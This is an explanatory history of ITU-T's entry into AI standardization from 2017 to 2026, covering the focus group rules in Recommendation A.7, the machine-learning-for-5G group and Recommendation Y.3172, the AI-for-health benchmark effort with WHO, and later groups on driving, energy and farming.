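# How ITU-T entered AI standardization, 2017 to 2026

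## How ITU-T makes standards and why it turned to focus groups for AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Its Telecommunication Standardization Sector, ITU-T, produces technical standards for communication networks, so that equipment from different makers and networks in different countries can work together. From 2017 ITU-T also worked on artificial intelligence (AI), starting in its own field with the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to run mobile networks, and later moving into health, driving and farming. It did this mainly through focus groups, which are temporary groups open to people outside ITU. A focus group can write reports and draft specifications, but it cannot issue a standard. Only ITU's members can do that, through permanent committees called study groups.

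### Members, study groups and the secretariat

ITU has three sectors, which handle radio spectrum, standards (ITU-T) and telecommunications development (Internet Society, 2024). All three answer to ITU's 194 member states. Governments meet every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest decision-making meeting, where they elect five officials (ITU, 2014), including the director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), ITU-T's secretariat.

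The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), a separate meeting that governs only ITU-T, also normally takes place every four years. Under its rules of procedure, Resolution 1 (ITU, 2022), the assembly creates and closes study groups, appoints their chairs and assigns them "Questions", which are defined areas of work. Between assemblies, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) reviews priorities and working methods. TSB organises the meetings and handles the documents. Members draft the standards, submitting written proposals and settling the text by consensus.

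The result is a Recommendation, which Resolution 1 defines as an answer to a Question or to part of one. It may describe a preferred way of doing a task or give guidance on technical and operational matters. ITU explains that conformance is voluntary unless national law or regulation makes it compulsory. A contract between a buyer and a supplier can also make it compulsory.

Companies and universities can join ITU-T alongside governments, but they do not all get the same rights. The table shows the rights listed in ITU's *Membership categories* and ITU's current standard annual fees. Small firms and some members from developing countries pay less.

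| Category | Annual fee for ITU-T | Study groups open to it | Part in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector Member | CHF 31,800 | All | Yes |
| Associate | CHF 10,600 | One | No |
| Academia | CHF 3,975 | All | No |

Recent growth has come largely from the cheaper categories. In a report to the assembly held in 2022, ITU counted 269 Sector Members and 221 Associates, up from 252 and 127 in 2016. A person without membership has little access to a study group. The chair may invite individual experts, who can present reports and join the discussion but cannot take part in decisions.

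Most Recommendations go through a fast approval procedure that ITU-T introduced in 2001. A study group meeting first gives its "consent", meaning it agrees the draft is mature. TSB then posts the draft online for a four-week "last call", during which member states and Sector Members can comment. If nobody asks for more than editorial corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation. If someone does, experts revise the text and post it again for three weeks, and a draft that still attracts comments goes back to the next study group meeting. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, the fast procedure takes two months on average, whereas approving and publishing a standard took around four years until the mid-1990s. Texts with regulatory implications follow a slower, traditional procedure.

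### The focus group rules in Recommendation A.7

ITU-T regulates focus groups through Recommendation A.7, part of a series on its own working methods. The 2016 edition was in force when ITU-T set up its first AI group. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Proposed Modification to ITU-T A.7 Recommendation* (2020) reproduces that edition with amendments the region proposed. Members approved a revised edition in August 2024, and its text appears in ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024). The procedure is much the same in the two editions, though the later one is stricter in places.

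Any member can propose a focus group. The 2016 edition calls for a written proposal, with terms of reference, at least twelve days before the meeting that will decide on it. There must be significant interest in the subject and a need to advance the study groups' work on it. The subject must also be one that no study group is already working on, or that none can handle at present. Normally, at least four members from different countries must commit to active support. The marked-up draft that ITU (2024) put before TSAG shows how members later tightened these tests. It removes "normally" from the four-member requirement, although Associates and universities now count towards the four. The subject must also have broad industry interest and market relevance, and must not be better suited to a lighter arrangement, such as a correspondence group or a new Question.

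If the subject of a proposed focus group falls within a single study group's mandate, that study group can approve the proposal at the same meeting, by consensus, after its chair has consulted the chairs of other groups that might be affected. It then becomes the parent group, which supervises the focus group and receives its output. If the subject spans several mandates, TSAG decides, and either acts as the parent or names a study group to do so. A draft that ITU circulated in January 2022 would have given TSAG sole power to approve focus groups, but the 2024 edition still allows study groups to approve them.

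In exceptional cases of urgent market need, members can also create a group between meetings, but only for technical matters with no regulatory or policy implications. The chair reviews the proposal with the vice-chairs and working party chairs. If they agree, the proposal goes online for four weeks. The chair may then set up the group if no comments remain unresolved; otherwise the decision waits until the next meeting.

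A focus group's terms of reference must state its scope, plan of action, expected deliverables (reports and draft specifications) and timetable. They must also explain why study groups could not do the work as efficiently. A focus group cannot alter its own terms. A.7 expects it to last 9 to 12 months, and it stops automatically unless the parent group agrees to an extension.

A.7 differs most from study group practice in its rules on participation. Any individual from an ITU member country who is willing to contribute actively may take part and submit technical proposals without joining ITU. However, participation "shall not be used as an alternative to ITU membership", and only members may join groups whose work affects the strategy, structure or operation of ITU-T itself. The chair must come from a member state or a Sector Member. The 2016 edition let outside experts serve as vice-chairs,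 but the 2024 edition removed that option.

Focus groups also have to fund themselves. Volunteers host the meetings, or the group makes its own financial arrangements, and the work must not add to ITU's expenditure or disrupt the study groups. A.7 makes exceptions for people with disabilities and representatives of developing countries. Since 2024, groups have had to report any financing they receive, which is sensible because an outside sponsor may have an interest in the resulting specification.

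Anything a focus group approves by consensus goes to its parent group for further consideration and is not itself a standard. ITU has described focus groups as "arms-length" entities, and this distance lets it admit people who pay nothing, because they gain no say over the final Recommendation.

A focus group should be able to produce a first text quickly, because it has one subject, sets its own meeting schedule and can adopt its own working guidelines. But its draft still has to go through formal approval as a Recommendation, which already took only about two months on average, so any time saved must come earlier, in gathering expertise and preparing material. Some of that time can be lost later. According to the summary in ITU's *Focus groups* (2024), study groups commonly had to rework the output because participants often had no experience of developing technical specifications.

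### A summit and a request from the telecom industry

One of two things that brought AI onto ITU's agenda in 2017 was a public conference, the first AI for Good Global Summit. ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology prize competitions, held it in Geneva on 7 to 9 June in partnership with 20 other UN agencies. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017) reports that more than 70 companies and academic and research institutes took part. When it announced the event that March, ITU (2017) named poverty, hunger, health and education among the problems AI might help to solve. The programme also covered the safe and ethical development of AI. The summit was a place for discussion and could not start or approve standards, but it was useful to ITU-T because it put it in contact with people who would never have attended a study group.

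The other was a more practical interest among telecom companies. Operators were preparing for 5G mobile networks, which would be more complex than earlier generations and would have to serve a wider range of devices. On 24 September 2017 the TSB director, Chaesub Lee, met chief technology officers in Busan. The draft agenda, ITU's *Ninth CTO Meeting* (2017), set aside 80 minutes for AI in telecommunications, with presentations from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson and the Korean operator KT. According to ITU's *Communiqués of the past two TSB Director CxO meetings* (2018), the executives expected machine learning to cut operating costs by making better use of scarce radio frequencies, detecting and fixing faults automatically, and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. They asked ITU to start with definitions and a survey of existing standards, and then to address architecture,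 interfaces and protocols.

An operator can put machine learning into its own network without consulting anyone else. At a second meeting, in Dubai on 7 December, 18 executives distinguished uses inside one network from uses that span several, and concluded that the latter require standard interfaces for control and negotiation between networks. When asked whether AI was a "silver bullet", they agreed that it was not yet one.

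These communiqués are reasonable evidence of what telecom companies wanted, although the director held the meetings and TSB circulated the communiqués. They are weaker evidence of demand from the wider AI industry. The Busan participants were mostly operators, equipment makers and research institutes, including Huawei, Nokia, Orange and Samsung. Google and Facebook were absent. The executives invited both to contribute to ITU-T, but on connections between data centres rather than AI.

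### Chaesub Lee's part

Lee had spent his career in the institutions that joined in this effort. He became a researcher at Korea Telecom, now KT, in 1986 and first took part in ITU work the following year. He later worked at ETRI, the Korean electronics and telecommunications research institute, and then at the university KAIST. According to the profile ITU published for his second candidacy as director, he was an editor from 1992 in Study Group 13, the ITU-T committee responsible for future networks, then rapporteur, working party chair and vice-chair, and chaired the group from 2009 to 2014. The profile also lists a focus group on next-generation networks, which he chaired in 2004 and 2005.

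Member states elected Lee in the first round of voting on 24 October 2014, according to ITU. The Asia Business Daily noted that he was the first Korean to hold the post. He served from 1 January 2015 until the end of 2022, when Seizo Onoe succeeded him.

Lee's case for focus groups changed little in those years. In November 2017, when ITU announced a new group on machine learning for 5G, he argued that such groups "define new directions in ITU standardization" and speed up studies in fields of growing strategic importance to the members. In his foreword to *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on communication networks and services* (2018), he linked the new group to the growing complexity of networks and expected it to define data formats and ways to protect security and privacy.

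By about 2020, Lee was arguing more broadly, in ITU's *International standards for an AI enabled future*, that the debate about AI went far beyond the scope of any single organization and that ITU needed to hear from people in other fields to learn what they expected of its standards. He traced the motives for later groups on health and driving to the AI for Good summits. He also wrote that focus groups typically last one to two years, up to twice as long as envisaged in A.7, which is somewhat at odds with the emphasis on speed. In 2022, Lee wrote in *Widening our tent for post-COVID standardization* that open platforms such as focus groups "help determine the way forward", while study groups, driven by their members, develop the standards.

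As a candidate for ITU Deputy Secretary-General in the 2022 elections, Lee told Telecom Review Asia that consensus takes time and can raise fears of missed opportunities, but that a decision reached that way carries great influence. Focus groups offered a way to start early and still decide by consensus at the end. The argument is coherent, but Lee's job included promoting ITU-T's work, and in none of these statements did he compare how long a subject took with and without a focus group.

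The director's formal powers are mostly organisational. The 2022 edition of Resolution 1 makes the director responsible for preparing meetings, managing staff and money within the approved budget, encouraging members to participate, and cooperating with other standards bodies. The director may also advise the assembly on how to organise the study groups. Under A.7, the director must be kept informed while members consider a new focus group, and announces the group once they have agreed. Neither the 2016 nor the 2024 edition of A.7 gives the director power to create a focus group alone, although an older ITU summary of A.7 mentions such a power for urgent cases.

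In 2017 Lee could bring executives together in Busan, put AI on the agenda and publish their request, but the request was not binding. Study Group 13, which Lee had once chaired, agreed that November to create the machine learning group.

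## The first machine learning group and how its drafts became standards

Study Group 13 met in Geneva from 6 to 17 November 2017 and held a tutorial on AI on the opening day. In eight written contributions, nine entities proposed a focus group on machine learning. According to ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2017), members debated the proposal in three informal "ad hoc" meetings. They then agreed to create the Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G (FG-ML5G), which would run for one year from its first meeting.

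The group had eleven supporters from nine countries, well above the four that A.7 normally required. Six were governments: China, Russia, Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Rwanda and Zambia. The others were the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, the operators KT and Tunisia Telecom, and two Korean universities, KAIST and HUFS. KT had been on the agenda in Busan. Huawei, Nokia and Samsung took part in that meeting but are not on the list of supporters. Formal backing therefore came more from governments and research bodies than from the companies whose request had helped put the subject on ITU's agenda.

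Slawomir Stanczak, head of the wireless department at Fraunhofer HHI, became chair. The vice-chairs came from KT, the University of Nigeria, the Russian institute NIIR and CAICT, a Chinese state research academy. The study group wanted the machine learning group to analyze what machine learning would require of future networks and to write draft specifications covering interfaces, architectures, protocols, algorithms and data formats.

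### Thirty months of work

FG-ML5G first met in Geneva from 30 January to 2 February 2018, starting the day after a public workshop on the same subject. It split into three working groups, and Fraunhofer HHI's *New ITU Focus Group* (2018) describes their tasks. One looked for promising uses of machine learning and determined what each would require. Another classified machine learning algorithms and examined their implications for 5G systems, including data formats. The third studied how network architecture would have to accommodate the algorithms.

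The group met again that year in Xi'an, San Jose and Tokyo. It held nine meetings in all, the last two online in March and June 2020, according to Kafle's *Network control with AI/ML*, a presentation from Japan's communications research institute, NICT.

According to a survey of the field in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ITU Kaleidoscope*, an academic conference, FG-ML5G had not yet made any document public. A comparable group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, had started almost a year earlier, in February 2017, and had released five specifications by June 2018.

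Study Group 13 also worked on machine learning without waiting for its focus group. In July 2018 it gave consent to Y.3170, a draft on using machine learning to assure quality of service in 5G networks, as ITU recorded at the time. This was eight months before it took up anything from FG-ML5G. Although Y.3170 covered a single application and the focus group was attempting a general architecture, the draft shows that the study group could write machine learning standards by itself.

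FG-ML5G also had some influence over that separate work. In November 2018 the study group's working parties approved two new machine learning projects on condition that the focus group agreed, which it did by February 2019. One of them became Y.3175, an architecture for quality of service, which the study group consented to in March 2020, according to ITU. A.7 gives focus groups no power over Recommendations, but the study group chose to let this one comment on which projects to start.

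FG-ML5G's planned year ended in January 2019. At its March meeting, the study group granted FG-ML5G's request for an extension, allowing it to continue until July 2020. FG-ML5G therefore lasted about 30 months, compared with the 9 to 12 expected under A.7. By the end, it had approved ten technical specifications and written a gap analysis, a survey of what existing standards did not yet cover.

### How a draft passes to the study group

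Under clause 8 of the 2024 edition of A.7, a focus group must send an approved draft to its parent group as a "temporary document", a type of ITU working paper, at least four weeks before the parent group's next meeting. FG-ML5G had already kept to this interval in 2020. ITU's *Transmission of five FG ML5G specifications and a gap analysis* (2020) is dated 22 June, exactly four weeks before the study group met.

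The study group then decides what to do with the material. If its members want a standard, they open a work item, which is a drafting project registered under one of the group's Questions. Members propose changes, editors revise the text, and the draft goes through the usual consent and last call. Members can also turn the material into a Supplement, which is informative and sets no requirements, or do nothing further with it.

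Study groups have often had to rework what they receive from focus groups, partly because focus group members are inexperienced. Appendix I of A.7 gives two other reasons: some drafts lacked the structure or content of a specification, and some focus groups had not coordinated enough with the study groups that would inherit their work. These problems are partly a result of openness, since focus groups are meant to attract outsiders, who are the least likely to know how ITU-T drafts its standards.

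Appendix I offers practical remedies:

- The terms of reference should state which deliverables are to become Recommendations.
- Those drafts should follow ITU-T's guide for authors and have the format of a Recommendation from the start.
- The focus group should share drafts regularly with the study group that will receive them.
- The experts who lead the work should have written ITU-T texts before, and the participants should receive training.

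However, the appendix is guidance and does not form an integral part of A.7.

ITU-T already knew about this problem, and had advice on how to avoid it, when it started FG-ML5G and its other AI groups. According to ITU's page for the 2016 edition, that edition merged the 2012 edition with an amendment without changing the wording.

The August 2024 edition goes a little further. It repeats the advice on experience and training in the main text, though it only "suggests" that leaders have drafting experience. Under a new item in Appendix I, each parent group is expected to count the Recommendations and informative texts that result from its focus group's deliverables. This is useful because without a count it is hard to tell whether focus groups are worth the effort.

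A stricter European proposal from before the 2022 assembly would have allowed a focus group only one extension, of at most 12 months, according to the comparison circulated by ITU (2022). Members did not adopt it. FG-ML5G's extension ran about 18 months past the group's original year and would have exceeded the proposed limit.

### Recommendation Y.3172

The architecture was the first FG-ML5G draft to become a standard. It became ITU Recommendation Y.3172, *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019). IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G.

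Y.3172 describes a common way to add machine learning to a network, whatever the task. Its central component is the machine learning pipeline, a series of steps that leads from the network's data to its behaviour. A collector gathers data from a source such as a base station, and a preprocessor puts the data into usable form. A model then produces a prediction or a decision. A policy step applies the operator's rules to that output, and a distributor sends the result to the parts of the network that must act on it. In Kafle's example, the pipeline analyses the location of users' devices together with measurements of the radio channel to schedule transmissions.

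The second component is the sandbox, a separate environment in which an operator can train and test a model before using it on live traffic. ITU (2020), in the study group's closing statement on FG-ML5G, said that operators were wary of putting machine learning directly into working networks, where unexpected behaviour could degrade performance. The models are complex, training data may be incomplete, and some methods learn by trying actions whose results are uncertain.

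A third component, the machine learning function orchestrator, manages the others. It sets up the steps of a pipeline and coordinates them across the network.

Y.3172 also lists requirements for these components and gives guidelines for fitting them into particular kinds of network, but it does not prescribe an algorithm. Kafle writes that ITU-T standardizes mainly requirements, frameworks and architectures in this field, while other bodies such as ETSI and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the main mobile network specifications, develop the detailed functions and interfaces. This scope is narrower than the plan of November 2017, which included interfaces, protocols and algorithms. It also falls short of the standard interfaces between networks that the executives in Dubai said they needed that December.

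FG-ML5G forwarded the draft under the title "Unified architecture for ML in 5G and future networks". The study group registered the work item on 4 March 2019, the first day of its meeting in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, and consented to the draft on 14 March, the last day. ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2019) describes the draft as the focus group's first stable document. Ten days left little time for rewriting, so the advice in Appendix I seems to have worked in this case.

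The day before consent, the study group's chair submitted a paper that ITU lists as *Concerns raised by Orange and TIM related to consent of draft recommendation* (2019). Orange and TIM are large operators, from France and Italy, and so were among the intended users of the standard. ITU restricts the text to registered users, and the public record does not include the operators' reasons.

Study Group 13 sent out six drafts together for last call, which ran from 1 to 28 April, and five passed immediately. ITU (2019) announced on 1 May that only Y.3172 had drawn comments that needed to be resolved, but it did not name the commenters. The revised text went through another review from 1 to 21 June and was approved on 22 June. StandICT.eu, a European project that tracks standards, lists 19 August as the publication date.

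Y.3172 was approved just under 17 months after the group's first meeting. About 13 of those months passed before the study group registered the work item, so the focus group's drafting accounts for most of the time. The formal procedure, from consent to approval, took 100 days, somewhat longer than the two months ITU gives as its average. These dates do not show an obvious gain in speed, but they are not enough to determine whether the study group would have been quicker or slower alone.

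### The other nine specifications

When the study group closed FG-ML5G in July 2020, it had turned four of the ten specifications into ITU-T publications. Another was nearly complete, and the study group had just received the other five. The table shows what happened to all ten.

| Subject of the specification | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Y.3172 | June 2019 |
| Use cases | Supplement 55 | October 2019 |
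| Levels of network intelligence | Y.3173 | February 2020 |
| Data handling | Y.3174 | February 2020 |
| Machine learning marketplace | Y.3176 | September 2020 |
| Model serving | Y.3179 | April 2021 |
| Sandbox | Y.3181 | September 2022 |
| Function orchestrator | Y.3187 | September 2024 |
| Managing network slices across several domains | Work item opened | July 2020 |
| Managing network slices with feedback from industrial users | Work item opened | July 2020 |

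Supplement 55 collects more than 30 uses of machine learning, such as predicting faults and allocating radio resources, and rates the requirements of each as critical, expected or added value.

Y.3173 gives operators a scale for rating how far a network runs itself, from level 0 (manual operation) to level 5 (full intelligence). It uses the engineering society SAE's levels of driving automation as a reference. The scale covers five tasks, including data collection, analysis and decisions. At level 2, the system carries out actions but people still make the decisions. At level 4, the system does everything on its own except interpret what the operator wants from the network, a task it shares with people.

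Y.3174 sets 56 requirements for collecting data, processing it and delivering the results. Y.3176 covers marketplaces, which are repositories where an operator can get models that others have built. It explains how the operator could select a model and move it into a sandbox or pipeline. Orange (2020) filed comments on that draft too, two weeks before the meeting that consented to it.

The last five specifications progressed less evenly. According to ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2020), the study group opened a work item for each of them in July 2020. The one on model serving, which means preparing trained models and deploying them where the network needs them, became a Recommendation about ten months after the handover, while the sandbox specification took more than two years.

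The detailed framework for the orchestrator took more than four years. The study group gave consent on 26 July 2024, and the framework was approved on 13 September (ITU, 2024), five years after the architecture that depends on it. The formal procedure lasted only seven weeks, so almost all the delay came earlier, while the study group had the draft. The draft may have needed heavy rewriting or been a low priority, but which of these caused the delay is not clear from ITU's records.

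At least seven of the ten specifications became Recommendations. The use cases became a Supplement, which is only informative, and the separate gap analysis remained an information document. ITU's summaries don't clearly show what happened to the two work items on network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones.

A specification could be useful before it became a Recommendation. In July 2020, nine months before the model serving Recommendation existed, ITU publicly released the group's own version of the text as *Serving framework for ML models in future networks including IMT-2020* (2020) and marked it as informative.

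The telecom executives had wanted definitions and a survey of standards first, but Study Group 13 published them only after the architecture, Y.3172. ITU lists an AI standardization roadmap from November 2022 and a glossary of machine learning terms from November 2025, more than six years after Y.3172.

### The 2020 challenge and evidence of use

ITU held a competition, the AI/ML in 5G Challenge, from March to December 2020 to encourage people to work with its machine learning architecture. TSB administered the competition, whose theme was how to apply the architecture in 5G networks. According to ITU, several hundred professionals and students had signed up by the end of July. The challenge introduced the standards to people outside the committee that wrote them, but using the architecture in a competition is very different from deploying it in a commercial network.

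ITU-T also told other standards bodies about the work. On 16 March 2020 FG-ML5G held a joint workshop with two ETSI groups, which ETSI (2020) credited with improving cooperation and understanding of what industry needed. The study group sent its closing statement to dozens of organizations, including 3GPP and the operators' association GSMA, for information only, and invited them to consider the results.

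China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE backed the later work items on model serving and the orchestrator, according to ITU, including its 2021 entry for Y.3179. Their support is evidence that they were interested in the standards, but not that they deployed them.

No operator appears to have said publicly that it runs its network according to Y.3172 or its companion Recommendations, and no vendor appears to have announced a product built to them. Use would be hard to detect, because an operator could follow the architecture without mentioning it or build a similar pipeline without having read it. The Recommendations are also free and voluntary, and they leave the detailed interfaces to other bodies, so they contain little to test a product against.

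## Focus groups for health, environment, driving, disasters and farming

In July 2018, less than six months after FG-ML5G began meeting, ITU-T's Study Group 16 set up the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) at a meeting in Ljubljana, in partnership with the World Health Organization (WHO). Study Group 16 is the committee for multimedia and was already responsible for the multimedia side of e-health, but ITU-T's members had much less expertise in health than in telecommunications. Operators and equipment makers had long sent engineers to ITU-T, while hospitals and medical regulators had little reason to join, so the new group depended heavily on people from outside ITU.

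### A common test for medical AI

ITU (2018) linked the new group to a session on AI and health at that year's AI for Good summit, where many proposals had raised the same issues. In research, machine learning systems were starting to match human accuracy at some tasks, such as classifying skin diseases in images, but few health services used them. The group's leaders later blamed the low use partly on the lack of recognized standards and an independent place to test the systems.

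FG-AI4H set out to supply both. Its terms of reference list eight goals. The most concrete was to develop open benchmarks "targeted to become international standards". A benchmark here is a fixed task with test data and a scoring method, so that a regulator or health ministry can compare AI models on equal terms. The terms of reference ruled out standardizing the medical algorithms themselves and gave the group two years from its first meeting, already about twice the lifetime envisaged in A.7.

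The group first met in September 2018 at WHO's headquarters in Geneva. Its chair, Thomas Wiegand, came from Fraunhofer HHI, as did the chair of FG-ML5G. According to a progress report circulated by ITU (2022), the vice-chairs included two WHO officials and Naomi Lee of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Officials from the American, German, Chinese and Indian medical regulators helped lead a working group on regulation, and the European Medicines Agency had an observer there. Their involvement mattered because a benchmark would have little effect unless regulators were willing to rely on it. By January 2022 the mailing lists had more than 500 subscribers.

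### Topic groups and a testing platform

Working groups dealt with matters common to all medical AI, such as ethics, regulation, data handling and clinical evaluation. Topic groups, eventually 24 of them, each designed a benchmark for one health problem. Makerere University in Uganda led the group on malaria detection, for example, and the Indian Council of Medical Research led the one on tuberculosis. Other groups worked on snakebite, dental diagnosis, falls among the elderly and counterfeit medicines.

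Each topic group was meant to write a "topic description document" to a common template, which ITU's *AI4H use cases* (2023) describes. The document first explained the health problem, the best existing way of dealing with it, and whether AI could offer a real improvement in care, cost or time. It then specified the test:

- the data that a model would receive and the output it should produce
- where the test data would come from and how experts would label them
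- the scores for measuring performance
- how the group would publish results and eventually retire the benchmark

The document also had to cover ethics and the regulations that applied to the product. Contributors had to declare conflicts of interest. This was necessary because companies that knew the technology well were helping to design tests that their own products might one day have to pass. Tencent Healthcare led the group on endoscopy, and two digital health companies, Ada Health and Healthily, led the one on symptom assessment.

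In 2020 FG-AI4H also began the Open Code Initiative, a project to build software for running the tests. Users would upload and label medical data on a cloud platform, submit a model, and receive a report on its performance. Teams of specialists in medicine, machine learning, ethics and regulation would use the platform to audit models. The progress report of January 2022 listed three planned phases: a prototype, a scaled-up version, and a service open to developers and regulators. More than 40 people had worked on the software by then.

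Eighteen months later the project was in its second phase. It had tried the prototype in several pilots, but the developers' next steps still included producing an example benchmark and deciding how the testing software would access test data, according to ITU's *Report of the 19th meeting (Meeting S) of the Focus Group* (2023). The group's final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, called the platform a proof of concept. Regulators could learn from it but could not yet rely on it to decide whether to approve a product.

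FG-AI4H built and operated a software platform, which is unusual for a self-funded focus group. It did so with the help of two grants from Fondation Botnar, a charitable foundation. ITU says the grants made the platform possible and paid for meetings that people from low- and middle-income countries could attend.

### Closure after five years

FG-AI4H continued past its original two-year term, and by January 2022 it had permission to run until that September. It then asked Study Group 16 for two more years. The study group granted one, requested a plan for finishing on time, and told FG-AI4H to find "a collaborative platform other than a Focus Group" for any remaining work. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* says that the focus group itself recognized the need for a long-term institution. Both accounts may be true, but the study group's decision suggests that ITU-T's members did not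 want to make a temporary group permanent by repeatedly extending it.

FG-AI4H held 19 meetings and completed 36 documents before it closed on 30 September 2023. The documents include general texts on ethics, regulation, data quality and clinical evaluation, as well as guidance on using digital technology in the COVID-19 pandemic. Only 15 of the 24 topic groups produced an approved topic description document. ITU archived the drafts of the other nine, which included the groups on heart disease, psychiatry and snakebite.

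Several of the general texts also remained unfinished, including the documents on acquiring and sharing data and the reference text on methods for assessing AI, which all directly concern the benchmarking plan. Agreeing on principles and good practice was easier than obtaining suitable medical data and turning them into a working test.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became prominent when FG-AI4H was close to closing, and ITU acknowledges that the group did not address them. Most of the topic groups had planned for tools that do one job, such as finding signs of disease in an image. A chatbot that answers any medical question is harder to test with a fixed set of cases. In July 2023, WHO staff who worked on ethics with the group were already drafting separate WHO guidance on large language models.

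### WHO, the study groups and the Global Initiative

WHO made the most visible use of the results. The focus group's ethics text also appeared as WHO guidance, which WHO promoted through regional workshops and an online curriculum. WHO planned to issue the regulatory text in July 2023 and follow it with a workshop in South Africa and an online course. It was also reviewing the text on clinical evaluation. WHO was probably a better publisher than ITU-T for documents of this kind, since health ministries already look to WHO for advice.

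Progress toward ITU-T standards was slower. At its meeting in Rennes in April 2024, Study Group 16 asked the experts on two of its Questions to review the 36 documents for "possible transposition" into study group texts (ITU, 2024). Study Group 16 then merged with another committee to form Study Group 21. Members were still discussing the FG-AI4H deliverables in June 2025, almost two years after the focus group closed, when the United Kingdom submitted a paper on them to the new study group (ITU, 2025). None of the 36 appears to have become a Recommendation by then. They remain informative only, and ITU specifies that a Recommendation may cite the overview of the topic groups only in its bibliography.

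Study Group 16 produced a Recommendation on a closely related subject by itself. F.781.2, *Quality assessment requirements for artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2024), covers software that helps medical staff make decisions. It sets requirements for checking quality throughout a product's life, from the choice of data and the design of the algorithm to later changes. The study group registered the project in November 2019, when FG-AI4H was about a year old, and approved the text in June 2024. FG-AI4H may have influenced the text informally, but ITU's entry for the Recommendation does not mention the group. The project took more than four and a half years, which is a long time for one standard, so the focus group method cannot fully explain the slow progress in health.

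The unfinished work went to the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched in July 2023. It has a wider purpose than the focus group. Besides developing guidance and standards, it is meant to share knowledge between countries, pool funding and help governments carry out AI programmes, starting with 12 to 18 countries. Participants at the last FG-AI4H meeting had said that funding was a common obstacle to turning research projects into products. They suggested that the new body could bring developers and funders together, with the three agencies supplying model contracts but taking no part in the deals.

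According to ITU, final decisions in the Global Initiative are made by a nine-member steering committee, with three members from each agency, rather than by consensus among the participants. This gives the work a permanent home and a clear line of responsibility, but leaves the volunteers with less independence.

Nearly 400 people from 42 countries attended the inaugural meeting in Riyadh in autumn 2023, according to ITU's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting*. Progress then slowed, and the steering committee did not meet until September 2024, when the agencies agreed to prioritize creating working groups. The second general meeting followed in Singapore in March 2025. The agencies have issued joint strategic guidelines for innovators, which Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* describes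 as a roadmap. The initiative has continued the partnership, but it has been closer to a policy and development programme than to the testing service that FG-AI4H first envisioned.

### Driving, the environment, disasters and farming

ITU-T used the same method for several other subjects. The table compares the focus groups on health (FG-AI4H), environmental efficiency (FG-AI4EE), and autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD). Lifetimes are counted from each group's first meeting.

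| Group | Parent | Created | Closed | Lifetime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-AI4H | Study Group 16 | July 2018 | September 2023 | 5 years | 36 documents, some also published by WHO; work continues in the Global Initiative |
| FG-AI4EE | Study Group 5 | May 2019 | December 2022 | About 3 years | Technical reports and specifications |
| FG-AI4AD | Study Group 16 | October 2019 | September 2022 | 2 years 8 months | Closed; some vehicle work continues in the study group |

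All three, like FG-ML5G, lasted far longer than A.7 provides for. The COVID-19 pandemic, which moved meetings online from 2020, may explain part of this, but FG-AI4H had already planned to run for two years before the pandemic. The limit in A.7 seems unrealistic for subjects that need a new community of experts. ITU noted that FG-AI4H took some time to build that community and decide which problems to tackle.

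FG-AI4AD wanted countries to agree on a minimum standard of driving for AI, on the principle that a self-driving vehicle should perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. It concentrated on how the vehicle behaves on the road, and based its work on the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968. At a workshop before the group's creation, the idea was called a "Turing test" for autonomous driving, after the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human.

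ITU-T could not impose such a threshold, because national governments and bodies of the UN Economic Commission for Europe set the rules for vehicles and drivers. The group could at most offer them a method. When it closed, ITU-T's Study Group 16 took over some of the work from this group and from an older one on multimedia in vehicles. Experts were still developing that work in 2024.

FG-AI4EE had a much broader remit. ITU's *FG-AI4EE* lists AI, augmented reality, cloud computing, nanotechnology and 5G among the technologies whose energy and water use the group examined. In late 2021 the group sent five documents to Study Group 13, which used them to update ITU's *Artificial Intelligence standardization roadmap* (2021), a draft catalogue of existing and planned standards. Being listed there helps make a report known but does not make it a standard. Study Group 5 returned to part of the subject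 in October 2026 with a new focus group on AI and energy.

According to ITU's *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization*, ITU also worked with UN partners on two other topics, running the group on natural disasters (FG-AI4NDM) with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, and the group on digital agriculture (FG-AI4A) with the Food and Agriculture Organization. Study Group 20, which handles the internet of things and smart cities, had created the farming group by late 2021. A group on autonomous networks (FG-AN), which stayed closer to ITU-T's traditional work, held its final workshop in November 2022.

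These partnerships affect how to judge the groups. FG-ML5G wrote for the engineers of Study Group 13, who turned most of its drafts into Recommendations. FG-AI4H also wrote for regulators, doctors and health ministries, and much of what they needed was advice on ethics or clinical practice that would make little sense as a telecommunication standard. Counting Recommendations alone understates what the health group achieved. But the group had also promised benchmarks that would become international standards, and it fell short of that promise.

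### AI work in the study groups themselves

Focus groups received most of the publicity but did only part of ITU-T's work on AI. In January 2020, TSB surveyed this work for TSAG (ITU, 2020). Ten of the 11 study groups covered reported some activity on AI or machine learning, though one of the ten had only proposals that members had just submitted.

Much of the study groups' own work had already led to standards. The survey lists at least eleven completed Recommendations from their projects, compared with one, Y.3172, from an AI focus group. Study Group 12, which works on call and video quality, was especially productive. It had used machine learning to build models that predict how good a voice call or streamed video will seem to the user. In January 2020 alone, it approved four Recommendations on video quality, one on testing models of speech quality, and one on diagnosing network faults.

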